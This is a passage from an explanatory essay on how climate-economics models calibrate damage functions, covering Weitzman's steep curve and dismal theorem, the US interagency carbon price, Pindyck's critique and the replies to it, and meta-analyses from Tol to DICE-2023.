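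The guess for 12 °C also affects the loss at temperatures the world may well reach this century. If the loss at 12 °C is 95% instead of 99%, and the loss at 6 °C stays at 50%, the exponent falls from 6.75 to about 4.35. The flatter curve has to start rising earlier to reach 50% at 6 °C, so the loss at 3 °C more than doubles, from 2.9% to 6.2%. This increase comes from fitting a single smooth formula through all the chosen points, not from any evidence about damage at 3 °C.

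### What the extra term does to the case for cutting emissions

Weitzman tested both curves in a deliberately crude model. Greenhouse gases build up to some level and stay there. There is no loss for 150 years, then the full loss occurs at once and is permanent. The eventual warming is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide causes. He set the median for a doubling at 3 °C, with a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C.

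He then calculated the share of their consumption people would permanently give up to avoid climate change altogether. The share rounds to zero with the quadratic curve, even at 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than three times the pre-industrial level. With his own curve, it is 2.4% at 550 ppm and 42% at 750 ppm, a concentration that some economic models treated as acceptable. He used a discount rate of 6%, high enough that he could not be accused of giving too much weight to the future.

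The 42% depends on almost everything else in the model, though. The table changes one assumption at a time, at 750 ppm.

| Assumption | Main case | Consumption given up in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Damage function | Weitzman's | quadratic: 0% |
| Chance of extreme warming | intermediate | low: 19%; high: 73% |
| Relative risk aversion | 3 | 2: 12%; 4: 78% |
| Yearly growth of consumption | 2% | 3%: 5%; 1%: 84% |
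| Years until the loss arrives | 150 | 200: 11%; 100: 75% |
| Highest warming allowed | 18 °C | 12 °C: 9%; 24 °C: 62% |

Weitzman presents this instability as his main finding. It counts as much against the 42% as against using the quadratic without question. When he put Nordhaus's preferences into the same model, with future welfare discounted at 1.5% a year and a risk aversion of 2, people would give up only about 1% of consumption, even with the steep curve. A modeller who discounts as Nordhaus does can therefore accept that 6 °C of warming would halve world output and still see little reason to hurry, at least if the loss is 150 years away.

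### The dismal theorem

These exercises drew on a mathematical result that Weitzman called the dismal theorem, published in 2009 in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss from an uncertain catastrophe has no upper limit, however unlikely the worst outcomes are.

1. People have to judge the range of possible outcomes from limited data, so they are unsure how wide that range is.
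2. Allowing for this second uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. The distribution gets a "fat tail", in which probabilities shrink slowly as outcomes get worse.
3. The worst outcomes push consumption towards zero, and nothing puts a floor under it.
4. Relative risk aversion is constant, so an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer.
5. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, each step further into the tail adds more to the expected loss than the step before. The total is infinite.

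Numbers in the 2012 article illustrate the last step. In its fat-tailed case, a doubling of carbon dioxide has a 6.4% chance of causing more than 6 °C of warming and a 0.8% chance of causing more than 12 °C, so the probability falls by a factor of 8. Consumption falls to 50% of what it would otherwise have been at 6 °C of warming, and to 1% at 12 °C. With a risk aversion of 3, the harm to welfare depends on one divided by the square of consumption, which rises from 4 to 10,000, a factor of 2,500. Because this increase far exceeds the fall in probability, the less likely outcome dominates the calculation. With a thin tail, the probability falls by a factor of tens of millions between the same two temperatures, so 12 °C hardly matters.

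This is why Weitzman had to set a maximum in his model, which he put at 18 °C "by fiat". Without it, the total in the fat-tailed case would have been infinite.

Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and aversion to risk is strong enough, and that many real problems do not meet these conditions. He also objected to the fourth step. If the value of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, people should be willing to give up almost everything they have to remove a tiny chance of extinction, from an asteroid for example. They plainly are not, and a rule that requires unlimited spending on every such danger cannot help anyone divide a budget between them.

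That is a strong reply to the infinite expected loss, from which we can learn little even about climate change. The mild DICE quadratic also gives an infinite expected loss when combined with Weitzman's fat tail and a risk aversion of 3, but the total grows extremely slowly as the model's maximum temperature rises. At a doubling of carbon dioxide, that maximum would have to be about 20,000 °C, several times hotter than the surface of the Sun, before people would give up even 1% of their consumption.

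The reply weakens the practical point much less, because that point doesn't depend on an infinity. Weitzman put the chance of eventually exceeding 6 °C at 750 ppm at about 19%, which is not remote, and at 6 °C the two curves differ by a factor of six. The policy then depends on a part of the damage function for which nobody has data.

Weitzman doubted another possible answer, that governments could see a disaster coming and change course in time. He cited calculations showing that if all emissions stopped suddenly after carbon dioxide peaked, about 70% of the increase over the pre-industrial level would still be in the air a century later, and about 40% after 1,000 years.

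### Other curves in DICE

In *Climate risks and carbon prices*, Frank Ackerman and Elizabeth Stanton (2012) ran DICE with combinations of two versions of the losses at low temperatures and two versions at high temperatures, one of which was Weitzman's. They also varied the discount rate and the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. With high damages, high warming and a low discount rate, the social cost of carbon for 2010 was almost $900 a ton, more than 40 times the official estimate of $21.

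The $900 figure combines three changes, each assuming the worst, so it is neither a best estimate nor a measure of the damage function's effect alone. The slopes of the two curves better indicate the effect of replacing the quadratic with Weitzman's curve, because the social cost of carbon depends on the harm from a little more warming. A small further rise in temperature does 2.3 times as much damage on Weitzman's curve as on the quadratic at 3 °C, and 5.6 times as much at 4 °C. The choice of curve therefore matters most when the world is already on course for high warming and the modeller gives weight to the distant future. Ackerman and Stanton's most extreme case has both features.

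### Twenty-one dollars a ton

Before 2009, US agencies had no common price for carbon dioxide. In one fuel economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for harm within the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. In 2009 the government convened the agencies to agree on a method. Their interim central value was $19 a ton, the midpoint of two averages of published results, $5 and $33.

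For the 2010 figures, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon ran DICE, PAGE and FUND with the same inputs for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, the discount rate, and the paths of population, output and emissions. It left everything else, including the damage functions, as the developers had set it, and gave each model equal weight. The central value for a ton emitted in 2010 was $21.4 in 2007 dollars, at a discount rate of 3%.

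Separating the models shows how little they agreed. The figures below are averages over the group's five scenarios.

| Dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, 2010 | 5% discount rate | 3% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 9 | 28 | 42 |
| PAGE | 7 | 30 | 49 |
| FUND | −1 | 6 | 14 |
| Average | 5 | 21 | 35 |

No model gave a figure close to the official value of $21. FUND gave $6 and the other two gave nearly $30, so without FUND the official value would have been $29. At a 5% discount rate, an extra ton of carbon dioxide was a small benefit to the world in FUND and a cost in the other two. The gap came largely from substantive disagreements, such as how much people gain from milder winters. An agency that used the $21 figure could not tell which side of those disagreements it had taken.

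A loss also meant something different in DICE than in PAGE and FUND. In DICE, damage lowers investment, which carries the loss into later years. In PAGE and FUND, the modeller fixes the path of output in advance, so this year's damage has no effect on next year's economy.

The three equally weighted models were also not independent, because Hope and Nordhaus had drawn on some of the same estimates. According to the group's own description of DICE, the model's allowance for catastrophe traces back to the 1994 survey, so the answers to that survey helped set the price of carbon in US regulations.

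The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon also published a fourth value, $65, to represent worse outcomes than expected. This was the 95th percentile of all the runs at a 3% discount rate. The DICE runs varied the amount of warming but kept the damage function fixed, so they still calculated losses at extreme warming with the quadratic that Weitzman had criticised. The group acknowledged that it was important to explore the effect of changing the damage functions, but left this for a future revision.

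## Pindyck's critique and the replies, 2013 to 2017

In his 2013 article "What Do the Models Tell Us?", Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked both the official price of $21 a ton and the three models behind it. He answered "Very little" in the first words of the abstract.

Pindyck argued that modellers are free to choose their inputs, and that reasonable choices lead to very different carbon prices. He considered the damage function the worst of these inputs, because neither theory nor data limit the choice. Economists also learn nothing from the models about catastrophe, which he thought should decide how strict climate policy is. Officials who use a precise figure from such a model are therefore relying on knowledge that nobody has.

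Two of the inputs Pindyck criticised, the discount rate and climate sensitivity, would remain in dispute even if economists knew the damage function exactly. The problems they raise are different from the problem of calibrating a function without data.

### Discounting and climate sensitivity

Pindyck wrote the discount rate as

R = δ + ηg

Here R is the yearly rate for discounting future consumption, and δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Consumption per person grows at the rate g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Pindyck thought that financial and economic data supported a δ of 2 to 5% and an η of about 1.5 to 4. With growth of 2% a year, the low ends of these ranges give a discount rate of 5% and the high ends give 13%. Economists who consider it unethical to favour people for being born earlier set δ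 to zero, which lowers the discount rate. Pindyck thought economics could not determine the right δ and left the choice to policy makers.

Metcalf and Stock (2015), in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, defended the government's use of the models but conceded this point. They did not expect economists to agree on a discount rate soon, because the disagreement reflects different philosophies. Better evidence on damages would not resolve it. A government can at least choose a rate openly and publish the results for other rates, as the working group did.

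Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, went further and argued that once people agree on a discount rate, they hardly need a model. Nordhaus got $11 a ton from DICE, while Stern's results from PAGE implied more than $200, mainly because they used different discount rates. The official figures for 2010 only partly support Pindyck, because the choice of model also mattered. At a 3% discount rate, the estimates from FUND and PAGE differed by a slightly larger ratio than DICE's estimates at 5% and 2.5%.

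Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Pindyck took a simple formula for it from the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker:

λ = λ₀ / (1 − f)

λ₀ is the warming without feedbacks and f is their total strength. One feedback is that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the warming by a quarter, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it, so a small error in f can become a large error in warming. An average across 22 published studies put the chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C at about 5%. Pindyck thought that even this figure implied more knowledge than scientists had. Metcalf and Stock left the question to climate scientists, though they noted that some 35 years of research had done little to narrow the range.

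They also drew a more hopeful lesson from the models' sensitivity to their inputs. Most of the disagreement over the social cost of carbon comes from assumptions about climate sensitivity, damages, catastrophe and the discount rate, so researchers know what to study. That is a good use for a model, but an economist can learn which guess matters most without believing the model's estimate of the social cost of carbon.

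### Neither theory nor data

Pindyck accepted that climate scientists can use physics to argue about climate sensitivity. But no economic theory implies that losses rise with the square of warming, or with any other power of it. He pointed out that Tol had introduced equations in FUND with the words "The assumed model is".

On theoretical grounds, Pindyck expected warming to slow economic growth, partly because money spent on sea walls and air conditioning is not available for research or new factories. DICE mostly treats damage as a loss of the current year's output. His argument is a reason to distrust DICE's damage equation, but it does not supply the numbers for a better one.

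Without theory, modellers fall back on common opinion. According to Pindyck, most of them choose coefficients that give almost no loss at 1 °C, 1 or 2% at 2 °C, and 2 to 4% at 3 or 4 °C. Nordhaus had supported his choice by citing an IPCC estimate of 1 to 5% at 4 °C, which the IPCC had taken from a survey of several integrated assessment models. Pindyck called this "a bit circular".

*Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the National Academies' review of the official method for the US government, found more such loops. It traced the economic and non-economic losses in the 2009 version of PAGE to a review of damages in four models, including PAGE's own 2002 version. For DICE-2010, Nordhaus had rescaled his older estimates using a survey that included results from earlier versions of the official models.

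Metcalf and Stock replied to the criticism about data by saying that researchers were collecting a great deal of it. Economists had begun to measure how hot weather affects growth, labour, health and crime. Others were estimating losses from the bottom up, for example by combining insurers' records of buildings on the US East Coast with elevation maps and the tracks of real and simulated hurricanes. Metcalf and Stock expected this work to produce much better damage functions.

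Pindyck knew of this research and thought it would improve knowledge of particular sectors. His "no data" claim was only that nobody has records of what happens to an economy in the 20 or 50 years after its climate warms by 5 °C. Metcalf and Stock described the new data as covering the small changes in climate so far, so their reply concerns the low end of the damage curve and does not answer his point about the high end.

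Even a well-measured effect can become a poor guide within decades. Research cited by the National Academies found that days hotter than 90 °F (32 °C) caused about 600 early deaths a year in the United States between 1960 and 2004. If people had remained as vulnerable as they were before 1960, the number would have been about 3,600. A curve fitted perfectly to the earlier period would therefore have overstated later deaths sixfold. The spread of air conditioning accounts for much of the difference.

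In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, Weyant (2017) blamed much of the uncertainty on incomplete science rather than on how modellers build the models. Pindyck largely agreed and did not accuse the modellers of negligence. Weyant's reply defends them but does not make their damage estimates more reliable. Weyant also distinguished highly aggregated models such as DICE from detailed models, which describe particular impacts and ways to cut emissions, often without adding all the harm into a single loss. Pindyck's objection to the damage function applies fully only to the aggregated models.

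Pindyck accepted either kind of model as an aid to thought. He praised Nordhaus's early work for helping economists understand how emissions, warming and output affect one another, and he considered DICE a good way to teach the subject. But he objected when governments used the models to set a price.

Climate damage researchers have conceded that the usual equation, a power function, is a matter of convenience. Diaz and Moore (2017), in *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts*, call it "simple, compact (if arbitrary)" and say it suited the limited computing power of the early models. Pindyck also softened his criticism slightly. In 2013 he wrote that damage functions had no empirical foundation. Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, said they lacked "much in the way of empirical evidence", though he still called them arbitrary.

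### Monte Carlo runs with an unknown equation

A Monte Carlo simulation runs a model many times with randomly drawn inputs, as Roughgarden and Schneider did. The Interagency Working Group made 150,000 runs for each discount rate, drawing 10,000 values of climate sensitivity for each combination of model and economic scenario.

In 2015 Pindyck argued that such runs cannot make up for ignorance of how warming affects output. Modellers do not know which probability distributions to draw from. He had tried three plausible distributions for warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people would pay to avoid it. Nor do modellers know the right equation. He compared the DICE equation, in which the share of output left after damage is

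1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

with one that has T³ in place of T².

He gave no figures for this comparison, but they are easy to add. Suppose π₁ is zero and the loss at 3 °C is equally likely to be 1%, 3% or 5%. Each of these losses determines π₂, and the equation then gives the loss at 6 °C.

| Loss at 3 °C | Loss at 6 °C with T² | Loss at 6 °C with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 3% | 11.0% | 19.8% |
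| 5% | 17.4% | 29.6% |
| Average | 10.8% | 19.0% |

With the squared term, a million runs would give an average loss of about 10.8% at 6 °C and no loss above 17.4%. With the cubed term, the average is 19.0%, higher than any loss in the first simulation, even though both simulations use the same beliefs about the loss at 3 °C. Running the first simulation more times makes the 10.8% estimate more stable but does not show that the equation is wrong.

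The modeller could also draw the equation at random. If both equations are equally likely, the average loss is 14.9% and the range runs from 3.9 to 29.6%. Weitzman's curve, with its 50% loss at 6 °C, would still be far outside that range. Someone also still has to decide which equations to include and how likely each one is. Hope faced the same choice when he made the exponent in PAGE random. The National Academies committee could find no document that gave a scientific reason for the distributions in PAGE's damage function.

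Pindyck went too far when he concluded that economists learn nothing from drawing arbitrary parameters for an arbitrary function. In Roughgarden and Schneider's runs, severe damage functions raised the carbon tax by more than mild ones lowered it. The same would happen with many other distributions, so economists can learn from a simulation that a single best guess gives too low a tax. But the size of the shortfall depends on distributions that the modeller has to make up.

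### Catastrophe and the direction of the error

Pindyck used "catastrophe" to mean a very large fall in human welfare, whatever the temperature. It could result from extreme warming, or from moderate warming that does far more harm than people expect. He argued that unless the discount rate is very low, the present value of the damage from the most likely outcomes is too small to justify deep cuts in emissions. The case for such cuts then rests on the small chance of a catastrophe.

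This premise depends on the discount rate, which Pindyck had called unsettled. At a rate of 1%, even ordinary losses a century from now matter a great deal. Metcalf and Stock also thought it was a mistake to look only at extreme outcomes, because ordinary warming is likely to disrupt vulnerable communities within a few decades.

DICE and PAGE both include catastrophe, so Pindyck overstated the case when he wrote that the models ignore it. The problem is the source of their numbers. According to the National Academies, Nordhaus kept using his 1994 survey for every version of DICE before 2013, and Hope used it as one of several sources for PAGE. Metcalf and Stock conceded that much more research was needed before modellers could deal with catastrophic risk. They also accepted that damage functions calibrated to comparisons between countries do not adequately represent events such as the melting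 of the Greenland ice sheet.

Stern (2013), in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, published alongside Pindyck's article, rejected the same damage functions but thought that they understated the losses. At 5 °C of warming, the loss is about 5 to 10% of output in DICE and 1 to 2% in FUND. On the 2008 DICE curve, the world would not lose half its output until warming reached about 19 °C. Stern thought that people might well be extinct long before that. He also criticized his own Stern Review, in which the worst case, warming of more than 8 °C by 2200, reduced output by only 35%.

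Most of these models also assume that warming does not slow underlying economic growth. With growth of 2% a year, output after a century is 7.2 times today's level, so even a 50% loss leaves it 3.6 times as large as today. Stern did not find it credible that growth would continue undisturbed through mass migration and war. If warming instead reduced growth to 1% for the whole century, output would reach only 2.7 times today's level, a larger loss than 50%. He suggested that modellers let warming destroy capital and land, damage institutions, make surviving equipment less productive and slow the learning that drives growth.

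Stern's view that the models underestimate damages is hard to reconcile with Pindyck's view that their damage functions have no basis, because nobody can tell from a baseless function whether it is too high or too low. Stern relied on evidence from outside the models. He put the chance of eventually passing 4 °C at around 20 to 60% on the emissions paths of the time. At that temperature, parts of southern Europe might resemble the Sahara, and hundreds of millions of people might have to move. The models left out migration and conflict on this scale, and Stern argued that no one could be confident that the cost would be small. This is a good argument that the models underestimate losses at high temperatures, although it doesn't show by how much. The argument is weaker at 2 °C, where the omitted harms are smaller and adaptation could offset more of them.

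In a message that Stern printed with his permission, Nordhaus wrote that the evidence was insufficient to extrapolate reliably above 3 °C. He called damage estimates at high temperatures "placeholders" that modellers need to run the model and should vary to see how much they affect the results. If so, the critics were right about the high end of his curve, and the remaining dispute was whether a government should use a price that depends on placeholders.

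### Why regulators wanted a number

Pindyck worried that a large computer model makes guesses look scientific. His example was the "Limits to Growth" debate of the 1970s, when Jay Forrester, Donella Meadows and others simulated a world running out of oil, copper and other resources. Pindyck thought the models just attached growth rates to a weak argument that ignored how rising prices lead people to use less and find substitutes. The public trusted the results partly because they came from a computer. He thought better of climate models, since their builders try to follow climate science and economics. But Nordhaus had been a leading critic of the earlier simulations, and his 1973 article on them had "Measurement Without Data" in its title.

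Metcalf and Stock replied from a regulator's point of view. US agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and an agency that declines to price carbon in effect sets the price at zero. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration declined to price carbon in its fuel-economy rules for light trucks, arguing that published estimates varied too widely. A federal appeals court rejected the decision in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". In 2014 a federal judge in Colorado overturned the expansion of a coal lease after officials removed their own estimate of climate costs from the final assessment.

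These cases are a strong argument against making agencies wait until the science improves, but Pindyck did not want them to wait. He saw emissions cuts as insurance, and he reported with some sympathy the proposal to start with a carbon tax at the official $21 or the updated $33 and adjust it later. Stern also considered the official price far better than zero. Agencies are legally required to choose a number, but that does not settle whether it should come from an integrated assessment model.

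The exact price had also mattered less in practice than the debate suggests. Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation that had depended on it. Energy savings alone usually justified efficiency rules, and the Clean Power Plan, a proposed limit on emissions from power stations, would have passed a cost-benefit test even at a carbon price of zero because cleaner air improves health. They expected the price to matter much more for a carbon tax, such as the $42-a-ton tax that two senators proposed in 2014.

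Since nobody could remove the uncertainty soon, Metcalf and Stock proposed judging the procedure for setting the price. It should use the best available science, report the uncertainty, be reproducible, include expert review and regular updates, identify what to research next, and be legally defensible and free from political interference. They thought the working group did fairly well by these standards but needed outside review and a fixed timetable. A good procedure makes a guess easier to find and correct, but the loss at 5 °C remains unknown, because anyone who reproduces the calculation also reproduces the guess.

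### The demand for documented damage functions

The National Academies committee tried to reconstruct the official damage functions from model code, papers and different versions of the models, but could not say with confidence how the modellers had calibrated them or how much each sector contributed. It found no documentation for the coastal losses in DICE-2010. Hope had not made the code for PAGE public.

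For the short term, the committee asked the working group to update the losses for individual sectors and describe every calibration quantitatively. It also asked the group to publish the losses used to calculate the price, showing how they change with temperature, income and population. If the group combined several models, the committee wanted it to account for the dependence between them. If three unbiased models share sources, their average is still unbiased, but the spread between them understates the true uncertainty.

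For the longer term, the committee recommended building a new damage module region by region and sector by sector. The module would report harm in natural units, such as deaths or lost crops, as well as in dollars. It would also include the cost of adapting, the effects of one sector's losses on another, and sudden changes in climate or society.

These demands address Pindyck's complaint about false precision better than his complaint about missing data. With full documentation, a reader could see that one percentage point of a 3% loss came from farming studies and another from somebody's judgement, but still would not know the loss at 5 °C. The committee acknowledged that scientists did not yet know whether damage becomes much worse beyond certain thresholds, and recommended asking experts how likely particular tipping points are.

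It did not recommend Pindyck's proposal to ask experts for the total loss to the world economy. Nobody can trace a single overall figure back to crops, deaths or floods and check each part.

### Pindyck's alternative

Pindyck compared the climate problem with the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No data or model could give a reliable probability of such a war, but analysts could still help governments judge the value of arms control by considering plausible cases. He proposed treating climate catastrophe the same way.

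1. Experts list a few catastrophic losses that could occur if governments do nothing about emissions.
2. They attach a rough probability to each.
3. An economist calculates B, the present value of avoiding those losses.
4. Experts estimate ΔE, the total cut in emissions that would avoid them.
5. B divided by ΔE gives a rough social cost of carbon.

As an illustration, Pindyck assumed a 20% chance of losing 10% of world output in 50 years' time, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%, which gives an expected loss of 7.5%. He did not calculate a carbon price from these figures, which would require several more assumptions. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion today and grows by 2% a year, and that avoiding the catastrophes requires cutting emissions by a total of 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide, a little more than half of what the world would emit in 50 years at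 its 2018 rate.

| Discount rate | Price per ton if the loss is permanent | Price per ton if it lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $474 | $44 |
| 4% | $148 | $26 |
| 5% | $62 | $16 |

The same catastrophes with the same probabilities give prices from $16 to $474. Pindyck acknowledged that the result depends on the discount rate. The duration of the loss matters at least as much here, and his outline leaves it open. Doubling ΔE would halve every price in the table.

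The ratio also gives the average benefit per ton across a huge cut in emissions, whereas the social cost of carbon is the harm from one more ton. Suppose the first half of the cut brings 80% of the benefit. With a permanent loss and a 4% discount rate, each ton in the first half is then worth $236 and each ton in the second half $59, although the average is still $148. To judge how the benefit is spread across the cut, experts need a view on how quickly the danger grows with emissions. Their estimate of ΔE therefore still depends on climate sensitivity and the shape of the damage function.

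So the method does not remove arbitrary judgement. Pindyck admitted that it is also a model, with expert opinion as its inputs, and claimed only that it was simple and transparent. He was right about the probabilities and the size of the losses. A reader who thinks a 5% chance of losing half of world output is too high can lower that probability and see the effect at once, which is much harder to do with a coefficient in a program of many equations. But readers cannot see the judgement behind ΔE unless the experts explain how they estimated it.

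Metcalf and Stock objected to a version of the proposal in which the experts could not use integrated assessment models, asking "Excel is OK, DICE is not?" That objection does not apply to the proposal as Pindyck set it out in 2015, which allowed experts to draw on such models. Their more serious worry is that officials tend to pick a panel to represent a range of views, so politics can affect the result through the choice of members.

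Pindyck expected experts to agree more easily about catastrophe than about the details of a model. The 1994 survey gives little support for this, since respondents' best guesses differed much more for 6 °C of warming than for 3 °C. Pindyck later surveyed a much larger group of experts about catastrophe.

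## Pooling published estimates, 2009 to 2024

In 2013, Nordhaus stopped using sector accounts to calibrate DICE. For the new version, DICE-2013R, he plotted published estimates of total loss against the warming assumed for each and fitted a curve through the points. Researchers call this a meta-analysis, a statistical study in which each observation is the result of an earlier study. Diaz and Moore contrast this top-down method with Nordhaus and Boyer's earlier work, which added up losses by sector.

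Many of the data points in Nordhaus's meta-analysis were themselves calibrated numbers, and several were his own. Because it had data points and a margin of error, the meta-analysis still looked much more like estimation than anything he had done before.

### Tol's collection

Nordhaus took his data points from Richard Tol, who built FUND. In a 2009 article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Tol had collected 14 estimates of the global loss from 13 studies. Ten were for 2.5 °C of warming, two for 3 °C and two for 1 °C. His fitted curve showed the world gaining from warming of up to about 2 °C and losing beyond that. Most of that gain came from one estimate, Tol's own from 2002, which put the benefit of 1 °C of warming at 2.3% of output.

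Tol published a correction in 2014. Two estimates based on PAGE had lost their minus signs in his table, so losses appeared as gains, and one of these errors had also affected the curve. He also added newer studies, and the new curve showed an average loss at every level of warming. The added studies made most of the difference, since refitting the original 14 points with the right signs barely reduces the gain at low warming. The correction also contained mistakes, and the journal's editors published another in 2015.

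Tol (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Total Economic Impact of Climate Change*, added more studies and again found a central estimate that is always a loss, but with a much wider confidence interval than before. More data usually narrow such an interval. One possible reason it widened is that the early studies agreed with one another partly because they shared sources.

Even with every sign correct, the points come from different teams that counted different harms, so they do not show how one economy's losses change as temperature rises. If the studies of 3 °C happen to include health and ecosystems while those of 1 °C cover only farms and energy, the fitted curve will bend upward whether or not losses accelerate. Tol himself warned in 2009 against treating the studies as a time series.

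### The extra quarter in DICE-2013R

Nordhaus's fit, with the loss in percent of output, was

loss = 0.2136 × T²

which gives 1.92% at 3 °C. He then raised the curve by 25% to allow for harms that the studies left out, bringing the coefficient to 0.267 and the loss at 3 °C to 2.40%. The manual for DICE-2013R, by Nordhaus and Paul Sztorc, lists the omissions: biodiversity, ocean acidification, political reactions, extreme events, catastrophes and uncertainty itself. Nordhaus and Sztorc noted that 25% was consistent with results from PAGE and FUND, but acknowledged that it was largely a judgement.

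PAGE and FUND offer weak support because their losses come partly from the same literature. Setting an allowance as a percentage also means that it shrinks when the studies report smaller losses, even though a study may report a small loss because it left a lot out.

The new method greatly reduced the explicit allowance for catastrophe. At 2.5 °C, Nordhaus and Boyer had estimated a loss of 1.02% of output from catastrophe alone. The extra quarter in DICE-2013R equals 0.33% of output at that temperature and has to cover every omission on the list. Some of the pooled estimates, including Nordhaus and Boyer's, already included catastrophe, but the regression averaged them with others that did not.

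### Two answers in 2017

Nordhaus and Andrew Moffat re-examined Tol's sources in 2017. They found many errors and some figures they could not reproduce, and were left with 36 usable estimates from 27 studies. They weighted each estimate by their own view of its quality and fitted a quadratic through the weighted median, which limits the influence of extreme values. They then added 25% for omissions, which gave an estimated loss of 2.04% at 3 °C. This review was the basis for the damage function in DICE-2016.

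In the same year, Peter Howard of New York University and Thomas Sterner of the University of Gothenburg used an overlapping set of studies to estimate a coefficient of 0.595 before any allowance, compared with about 0.18 for Nordhaus and Moffat (*Few and Not So Far Between*, 2017). With the same 25% added, their estimated loss at 3 °C is 6.7%, which excludes catastrophe and is still more than three times Nordhaus and Moffat's figure.

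They had assembled 49 estimates from 41 studies and discarded six for reasons such as an arbitrary cap on the loss. They judged 17 of the remaining 43 to be duplicates, either because the same author had since updated the estimate using the same method or because it was built from estimates already in the pool. They also excluded the five remaining estimates for warming above 4 °C from their preferred regression, which left 21.

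The table shows how these exclusions change the estimated losses at 3 °C. The losses are calculated from the coefficients that Howard and Sterner report, before the extra 25% is added.

| Estimates in the regression | Ordinary loss | Extra loss from catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 °C, with duplicates (38) | 3.0% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Up to 4 °C, without duplicates (21) | 5.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |
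| All temperatures, with duplicates (43) | 2.4% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| All temperatures, without duplicates (26) | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

Removing duplicates from the estimates up to 4 °C raises the ordinary loss by about 80%. Older estimates tend to be lower, and later authors reuse them more often, so counting every reuse as new evidence lowers the curve. Removing duplicates makes much less difference if the five high-temperature estimates stay in. The total loss is steadier than its ordinary or catastrophic part, because changing the pool mostly moves losses between the two. A modeller who uses only the ordinary part, as Howard and Sterner did in their base case, is using a less stable figure than the total.

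One of the five high-temperature estimates, a loss of 99% at 12 °C, is a number Weitzman picked for his own curve. It accounts for 40% of the mean loss of 9.45% across the 26 non-duplicate estimates. Howard and Sterner had good reason to leave it out of their preferred regression, but its presence in the dataset shows how easily researchers can treat another modeller's assumption as an observation.

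### What the studies count

Howard and Sterner's other main change was to control for what each study covered. Their regression has separate terms for estimates that count only market losses, include catastrophe or allow for effects on productivity. Without these terms, a study that omits health and ecosystems would count as evidence that the total loss is small.

The coefficient for market-only studies is −0.622, which almost exactly cancels the 0.595. Studies that count only market losses and ignore productivity therefore show about zero loss on average. The 5.4% at 3 °C depends on the studies that also value things people do not buy and sell. The 1994 survey showed the same divide.

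The result is also imprecise because there are so few estimates. The standard error on 0.595 is 0.190, so a rough 95% range for the ordinary loss at 3 °C is 2 to 9%. Howard and Sterner describe their ordinary losses as statistically higher than the fit behind DICE-2013R, but the p-value is 0.08, above the usual 5% threshold. There is much stronger evidence that the total including catastrophe is higher, with a p-value of 0.003.

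*Between Two Worlds* (2022), a working paper, traces the gap between the two 2017 results to both statistical method and judgements about which studies to look for, which to keep and how to weight them. Combining the two datasets and applying Nordhaus's quality weights with better statistical methods gave a loss of about 7 to 10% at 3 °C, so his weights alone cannot explain most of the gap. Other weighting rules widened the range to 7 to 16%, and the upper end was sensitive to the choice of rule.

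Tol rejected both pools. According to Tol, Howard and Sterner appear to have misread some papers and counted some estimates twice, and Nordhaus and Moffat's weights are arbitrary. He also analysed studies of climate and studies of year-to-year weather separately, while Howard and Sterner had put them in one regression. Howard and Sterner's main claim was that others had counted estimates twice, so the charge of double counting is awkward for them. But deciding what is a duplicate takes judgement. Howard and Sterner kept four estimates whose authors had started from other people's figures, because they thought those authors had changed the figures substantially.

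The choice between the two 2017 results directly affects the carbon price. When Barrage and Nordhaus tested an alternative damage function, they used Howard and Sterner's curve with the 25% and catastrophe included, which gives a loss of 9.0% of output at 3 °C. This more than doubled their estimate of the social cost of carbon.

### The 3.12% in DICE-2023

For the main version of DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus kept the approach of Nordhaus and Moffat and added newer studies, mostly from a 2021 survey of the literature. The loss at 3 °C has three parts:

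| Part | Loss at 3 °C | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies | 1.62% | 52% |
| Tipping points, from one study | 1.00% | 32% |
| Judgement about other omissions | 0.50% | 16% |
| Total | 3.12% | 100% |

Almost half of the loss, 48%, comes from one study and one judgement. Without them the coefficient would be 0.0018 instead of 0.003467.

The judgemental allowance of 0.5% replaces the old 25%. It covers uncertainty, harms that nobody has quantified reliably, and recent research outside the pool. Barrage and Nordhaus say that the pooled studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. They give no calculation to show why these omissions justify 0.5% rather than 0.2% or 2%. An allowance of 2% would have raised the total to 4.62%.

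It is unclear how much the new curve differs from the old one. Barrage and Nordhaus report that the pooled part rose from 1.22% in the previous version and that the damage coefficient nearly doubled. But in Nordhaus's published version of DICE-2016, damages at 3 °C are about 2.1% of output, so the new figure of 3.12% is only about one and a half times as high. Removing the 25% addition from Nordhaus and Moffat's 2.04% also gives 1.63%, almost the same as the supposedly higher pooled figure for 2023.

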